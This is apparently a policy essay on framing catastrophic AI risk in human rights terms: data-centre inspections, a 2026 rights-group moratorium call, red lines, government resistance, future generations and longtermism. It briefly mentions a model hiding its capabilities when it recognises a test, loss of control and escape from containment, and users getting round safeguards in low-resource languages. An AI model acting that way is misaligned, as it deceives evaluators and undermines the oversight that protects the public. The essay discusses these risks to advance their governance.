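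Human rights lawyers normally ask whether such a measure has a clear basis in law, serves a legitimate aim, and is necessary and proportionate. Inspecting a few dozen huge data centres would probably pass this test, because their owners are large companies and inspectors could check the scale of a training run without reading anybody's messages. A rule tracking everyone who bought a powerful graphics card would probably fail.

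Supporters of the human rights approach count these limits as a strength. Geneva Centre's *Presentation of OHCHR’s Mapping Report on Human Rights* (2024) describes human rights law as guardrails that help people gain the most from technology while containing its harms. Expected-value reasoning, by contrast, has no obvious stopping point. If 80 million expected lives are at stake, it can seem reasonable to monitor everyone's laptop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explored where such reasoning might lead in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagining everyone wearing a device that continuously films them so that no one could secretly build a weapon capable of destroying civilisation. A campaign that accepts human rights limits from the start can credibly promise that it doesn't want such surveillance.

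A commitment to human rights could make dangerous AI systems harder to detect. Inspecting large data centres works only while such systems need them. If people could one day train or run one on equipment that fits in a garage, the measures that human rights law easily allows might not find it.

### Which safety requests survive

Human rights organisations make some of the same requests as AI safety groups. IHRB's submission to the Global Dialogue, for example, named loss of control as a possible source of large-scale harm and asked for mandatory disclosure of incidents. Rights language does not remove the technical limits of outside evaluation. Häggström warns that no amount of testing can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a model may hide its capabilities if it recognises a test.

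The proposal to halt development changes the most because, according to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the precaution that the human rights office recommends applies to deployment. A developer could obey a ban on deployment and keep training a more powerful model in its own data centre.

| Safety request | What it tends to become in rights language | Does it survive intact? |
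|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A duty to report incidents that harm people's rights or threaten life | Yes, if the duty covers escapes that harmed nobody |
| Outside evaluation | Independent audits and human rights impact assessments | Yes, if evaluators also test dangerous capabilities and containment before release |
| Capability thresholds | Bans on particular uses, with Türk's "too powerful" test as an exception | Partly, because somebody still has to define the thresholds and apply them to unreleased models |
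| Halt to development | A ban on deployment where states can't reduce the risks | No, because training can continue |

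## Which allies the language wins and which it puts off

On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for a worldwide halt to both the development and deployment of frontier AI, which went further than the UN human rights office had recommended. Human rights groups can therefore be as demanding as the most worried AI safety campaigners, though it is unclear whether the language of human rights law led them to that position.

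### The moratorium call

*MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), from the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, reproduces the statement. IFEX is an international network of free-expression organisations. The signatories work on issues including labour rights, gender justice, racial justice and the environment. They define frontier AI as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm to people.

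They want governments to stop the development, financing and sale of these models immediately and to start negotiating a binding agreement. The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

- Independent assessors certify models before release, and check that containment and shutdown mechanisms work.
- Companies disclose serious incidents, failed tests and what they spend on safety.
- Companies carry out human rights and environmental due diligence, with civil and criminal liability for executives.
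- Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including self-improvement that could outrun containment.
- Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

An AI safety group could have written the conditions on certification, disclosure and uncontrollable capabilities, but the due diligence condition comes from the business and human rights movement.

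The signatories write that "the harms are already here", mention experts' warnings of an existential threat, and then list fraud, surveillance, misinformation and the loss of entry-level jobs. They say they have documented the present harms themselves, but attribute the existential threat to experts. They blame both dangers on a few companies racing ahead without binding rules, so a reader can support the moratorium without deciding which is worse.

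The rights groups' call for a halt mentions neither the right to life nor future generations. It starts from the fact that developers now accept the need to slow down. The call came 17 days after Dario Amodei's essay and 15 days after Volker Türk's open letter, but it refers only to the developers, not to Türk. It is good evidence that rights groups will join a campaign against catastrophic AI risk, but it does little to show that a legal argument about Article 6 of the ICCPR, which protects the right to life, will recruit them.

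Some of these groups now use language that many safety campaigners avoid. The Business and Human Rights Centre publicised the statement on a page titled *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, and also ran an opinion piece headed *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*.

Other rights advocates disagree about the remedy. On 2 October, MAP-AI, a project run by a research centre in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, published its own open letter. According to the Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter*, the signatories welcomed the concerns of AI company leaders and employees but wanted them to "reinforce, rather than displace" attention to harms that others had documented for years. They preferred several overlapping initiatives to a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. They also asked that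 AI rules be narrowly tailored and subject to due process. An AI safety campaign that wants a treaty with inspectors would find support among the moratorium's signatories, but MAP-AI's signatories would be sceptical.

### Whether rights groups have changed their minds

Groups concerned with large-scale AI risks and researchers concerned with present harms started on bad terms. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, one of the former, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause for six months. The AI researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Two months later, the heads of several AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. According to UNCTAD's *AI and data risks*, critics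 pointed out that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who had each signed one of these warnings, had not paused development at their own companies, though they could have.

These critics suspected that talk of extinction made the companies' products sound impressive while drawing attention away from what the products were already doing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) argued that the perceived conflict between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" affected how much people working on AI could trust each other and collaborate. Political differences made this worse. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground* describes the ethicists' concerns as close to those of the contemporary left, and many people on the other side as closer to techno-libertarians or national security hawks. Both camps faced the same opponents in the technology industry.

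Not every rights organisation was hostile, even in 2023. That year, IHRB's *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity?* treated uncontrolled advances in AI as a possible existential threat, and criticised governments and companies for largely leaving human rights out of their response. IHRB's 2026 submission to the UN made this position more specific by naming loss of control.

Opinion among rights groups seems to have moved. On 8 July 2026, the day after the Global Dialogue ended, 180 people from civil society, government, industry and universities met at the UN's offices in Geneva. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), participants in a session on human rights asked for red lines and for "developer obligations regarding controllability", the second of which would have been surprising at a human rights meeting in 2023.

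Speakers in another session complained that AI safety research had concentrated on what frontier models can do and neglected the conditions in which people use them. They said, for example, that users can get round a model's safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data. Safety campaigners should welcome this criticism, because a safeguard against helping somebody make a biological weapon does little good if it fails when the person asks in Hausa.

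The objection from rights groups has therefore narrowed. Many now accept that catastrophic risk belongs on the agenda, as long as it does not displace everything else. But cooperation is still limited. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Jason Pielemeier (2026), the Global Network Initiative's executive director, compared the MAP-AI letter with three other open letters on AI from July to October 2026, including one by employees of AI companies. He found that all four supported independent oversight, but their organisers had worked separately and relatively few people had signed more than one.

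### Which red lines overlap

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* distinguishes limits on uses (what people may do with AI) from limits on behaviours (what a system may be able to do). It gives examples of both without endorsing any particular one.

Human rights organisations mostly think in terms of how AI is used. The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) asked the Global Dialogue for recommendations on "prohibited AI practices and use cases". Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, reserves red lines for harms inherent in a system's purpose, which no safeguard could make acceptable. Social scoring fits that definition well, but loss of control does not, because a general-purpose model can have a harmless purpose and safety researchers want to prevent its escape by improving the safeguards.

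Participants at the Geneva meeting proposed a more helpful formula, saying that red lines should come from international human rights law and cover AI "uses, applications, or characteristics" that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights and dignity. An advocate could argue that being impossible to shut down is such a characteristic. The participants also urged policymakers to act on documented harms instead of waiting for scientific consensus. Although they were not discussing extinction, a group that refuses to wait for consensus on surveillance will find it awkward to demand scientific certainty about loss of control.

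The Elders' March 2026 declaration, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, calls for urgent action in three areas: peace and security, human rights and the rule of law, and the environment. It proposes no specific prohibitions. At least seven of its sixteen signatories had also signed the Global Call, including Mary Robinson, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The declaration warns that biological, chemical and nuclear risks could be catastrophic, but does not mention losing control of AI. Bengio and Russell signed it even though both have warned about loss of control for years.

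| Subject | Global Call's examples | The Elders | Rights groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Ban on use | Named as a present harm | A long-standing demand |
| Autonomous weapons | Ban on use without meaningful human control | Criticism of premature military use | A long-standing demand |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Ban on deploying systems that help people make them | Named as a possible catastrophe | No separate demand in the moratorium's conditions |
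| Self-replication or self-improvement | Ban unless people explicitly authorise it | Not mentioned | Ban in the moratorium call if it could outrun containment |
| Systems that people cannot shut down | Ban on development | Not mentioned | Certified shutdown mechanisms in the moratorium call |

Surveillance and autonomous weapons are the safest common ground with rights groups, which have worked on both for years. For example, *AI red lines* (2024), by the free-expression organisation Article 19, argues for prohibiting some uses of face recognition. The overlap on uncontrollable systems is newer and depends largely on the call for a moratorium.

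The Global Call's organisers held six workshops in the six months after its launch, and report that the same six risks came up at every one: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Mass surveillance is on their list of examples but is not one of the six. A rights group could reasonably suspect that its main demand had helped to attract signatures and then dropped out once the experts started work.

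### Safety campaigners who prefer other words

Some people worried about extinction from AI prefer to name it directly. The one-sentence statement quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion. Such a statement could also attract scientists and company heads who disagreed about nearly every policy.

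Another reason is that officials may not act on a danger that a text does not name. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, Oxford researchers complained that a UN advisory body had conspicuously left out explicit references to existential risk and had alluded to the precautionary principle without applying it to that risk. The Declaration on Future Generations supports their concern, since governments can now point out that it mentions neither AI nor extinction.

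The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it, decided in its 2024 communications strategy to state its views bluntly. It argued that audiences are tired of political theatre and can tell when somebody is manipulating them. A rights-based campaign can be honest too, but only if its members believe that governments have a duty to protect people from catastrophic AI risk, and do not simply find the argument convenient.

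Security language appeals to those who care most about Washington and Beijing. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* describes several countries coming to agree that somebody should test models for a few extreme dangers before release. China's Shanghai AI Lab, for instance, requires such tests. Two governments that disagree about censorship or prisons can still agree to check whether a model helps people make a virus. The drawback is secrecy, because some governments will classify their evaluations, while rights groups want companies to publish failed tests.

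People inside AI companies have another reason to avoid accusing their government. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Pielemeier counted 1,386 signatures by November. Fortune (2026) described the document as a request for the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. A right-to-life complaint would have accused the same government of breaking international law.

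Some campaigns appeal to several concerns at once. CBS News quotes a 2025 statement that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The preamble lists lost civil liberties, lost dignity, national security and extinction as separate worries. Prince Harry and Steve Bannon both signed the statement, and they could support its demand without agreeing on why it mattered. That kind of agreement is harder to get when a campaign asks for a finding that a particular right has been violated.

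### Governments that resist human rights language

Most governments accept human rights in principle but dislike foreign criticism of how they treat their own people. They complain that the UN is selective, pursuing its enemies and sparing its friends, or that it interferes in their domestic affairs.

The United States and Russia both opposed a second term for Türk. His office has documented civilian deaths from Russian attacks on Ukraine, and he has criticised American immigration detention. The General Assembly suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council in 2022 over the invasion, and the Trump administration accused the Council of shielding abusers when it withdrew the United States in 2025. An AI proposal that comes through these institutions would face the same hostility, although neither government's quarrel was about AI.

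China calls subsistence and development the primary human rights, and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative stresses national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI. Many developing countries sympathise. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a UN report on abuses in Xinjiang. A resolution on AI that sounded like a judgement on particular governments could split the Council the same way.

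The governments keenest on rights language sometimes make it more likely to put off China. The Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that promotes human rights on the internet, used its *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) to commit itself to AI rules "not shaped by authoritarian interests". Chinese diplomats will take that phrase as a reference to China. Even the coalition's support may not extend to loss of control. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* lists surveillance, censorship, discrimination and disinformation among the dangers.

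Yet the words "human rights" do not always put Chinese institutions off. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese developer Z.ai both signed the Global Call, which warns of "systematic human rights violations". Its organisers also point out that all 193 UNESCO member states, including China, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Governments and institutions will sign a general principle that accuses nobody more readily than a complaint, but they can also ignore such a principle more easily.

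Advocates have some receptive governments to approach. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). But in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, Risse holds that AI regulation can serve human rights only if regulators can, in practice, make and enforce rules over the main developers. He thinks that none of the American, Chinese and European systems genuinely serves human rights. The governments most comfortable with human rights language mostly lack the ability to regulate these developers, while the United States and China, which have the most, are the least likely to welcome a complaint.

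### Present needs and future people

Some developing countries have good reasons to like future-generations language. Small island states have used it for decades to argue that rich countries' emissions will leave their grandchildren without a home. Jamaica co-led the negotiations on the 2024 Declaration, and Vanuatu led the campaign for the International Court of Justice's opinion on climate change. The same complaint, that a few rich countries are risking everybody's future, can be made about AI.

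Other delegates hear talk of future generations as a reason to make their own countries wait. A health minister whose clinics lack electricity may wonder why diplomats are spending time on people who will be born in 2150. This worry is stronger with AI because many countries want more of it. At the Geneva meeting, participants called financing the largest and least-discussed part of the gap between countries in AI. They wanted a safety system that "does not concentrate expertise and resources in the West". If campaigners for future generations propose limits on training large models but no way to widen access to AI, they may appear to be protecting an American and Chinese lead.

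A UN commission chaired by Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway who later signed the Elders' declaration, gave the best-known answer to the tension between present and future needs in 1987. It defined sustainable development as meeting the needs of the present without compromising future generations' ability to meet their own, and added that the essential needs of the world's poor should have overriding priority. An AI safety proposal could follow the same pattern by combining limits on dangerous systems with money for testing laboratories in poorer countries and access to models that have passed the tests. That would ease some of the suspicion that protecting future generations means neglecting the poor today, but it would not satisfy a government that wants to train frontier models itself.

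### Abortion and the rights of the unborn

The anti-abortion movement already uses "rights of the unborn" as a slogan. Feminist organisations fear that if UN texts recognise rights for people not yet born, lawyers will use those texts to argue that embryos have rights. The fear has a basis in existing law. The American Convention on Human Rights protects life "in general, from the moment of conception", although the Inter-American Court ruled in 2012 that an embryo is not a person under that provision.

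The Maastricht Principles on the rights of future generations state that they recognise no right of an embryo or fetus to be born, and that nobody may use them to interfere with decisions about pregnancy or abortion. The Declaration on Future Generations leaves more room for dispute. It covers generations that do not yet exist, and an opponent of abortion could argue that an embryo does exist and so has an even stronger claim.

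The risk of putting off allies is greatest when an advocate argues that extinction is terrible because trillions of possible people would never be born. A listener may infer that preventing any birth is a loss of the same kind. A safer argument is that whoever is alive in 2100 will need a world they can control. This implies no duty to have children, just as a town's duty to keep its future school safe does not oblige residents to have children to fill it.

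The right to life may also put off potential allies because of its connection to abortion. In General Comment 36, the Human Rights Committee tells states to provide safe and legal access to abortion in certain cases, including where a pregnant woman's life is at risk. Governments that oppose abortion may therefore distrust the text the AI argument relies on. In the United States, by contrast, many people associate the phrase "right to life" with opposition to abortion, so it may please conservatives and worry progressives.

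Recent AI campaigns have brought conservative and progressive groups together. The Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the American Federation of Teachers all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026. The signatories of September's moratorium call include gender justice groups. Referring to the "rights of the unborn" could break up either coalition, but referring to "the needs and interests of future generations" probably would not.

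### The association with longtermism

Longtermism gives critics another reason to distrust future-generations language. Gebru and her co-authors objected to the 2023 pause letter partly because they thought longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology, was behind it. They argued that longtermism let wealthy people worry about imagined descendants while ignoring people already being harmed by technology.

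Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis on the far future is one source of this distrust. He tentatively suggested that saving a life in a rich country might matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers, so saving lives there could have larger long-run effects. Many longtermists give large sums to save lives in poor countries, and Beckstead was discussing one consideration with other things equal, but that qualification is unlikely to reassure a diplomat from a poor country who reads the passage. The movement's reputation also suffered when Sam Bankman-Fried, formerly one of its largest donors, went to prison for fraud.

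Even advocates who argue only about people alive today should expect questions about longtermism, because some of their allies have roots in the movement. Effective Altruism Sweden, for example, signed the Global Call. A campaign would do better to acknowledge the connection and explain which of its demands, if any, depend on longtermism than to have an opponent reveal the connection during a negotiation.

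### What cooperation would require

Rights organisations have reason to be wary of a safety group that first takes up human rights shortly before a UN meeting. They spent years documenting surveillance and discrimination while some AI safety advocates treated these as minor problems. If the group mentions Article 6 in a speech and then lobbies only for tests of biological weapons risk, rights organisations will probably conclude that it uses their language without sharing their concerns.

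People can work together for different reasons, so a safety group could say openly that it fears loss of control most and also supports a ban on mass surveillance. It would then have to do some work on surveillance that brings it no direct benefit.

Rights groups have given AI safety groups plenty of opportunities to support them. In July 2026 Save the Children, Amnesty International and others asked governments for ten measures to make AI safe for children. ICNL, which works on the law governing civil society, raised concerns about surveillance and AI-generated child abuse material in the same week as it called for red lines. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, told the Global Dialogue that people need agency as well as access to AI. A safety group could start by signing such statements, but lending a lawyer or technical expert for six months would be more convincing.

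The hardest moment would come in a negotiation. Suppose a draft resolution contains an incident-reporting rule for frontier developers and a ban on live facial recognition in public places. On the last night, a government offers to accept the reporting rule if the sponsors drop the ban. If a safety group urges the sponsors to agree, it gets the rule it wanted, but its partners are unlikely to help it again. The safety group and its partners should therefore decide before the talks which demands neither will trade away.

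Rights groups, for their part, would need to defend rules on containment and shutdown when a government offered them a stronger privacy clause instead. They would have to accept that inspectors need some information about who is training powerful models, while safety groups would accept legal limits on how inspectors collect and use it.

A safety campaign cannot support every rights demand without losing other allies. In June 2026 a group of organisations published the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*. Signing it would give rights organisations good evidence of a safety group's commitment, but defence ministry officials might stop talking to the group. A group that depends on those officials for access to classified tests would do better to tell its human rights partners about this than to promise support it cannot give.
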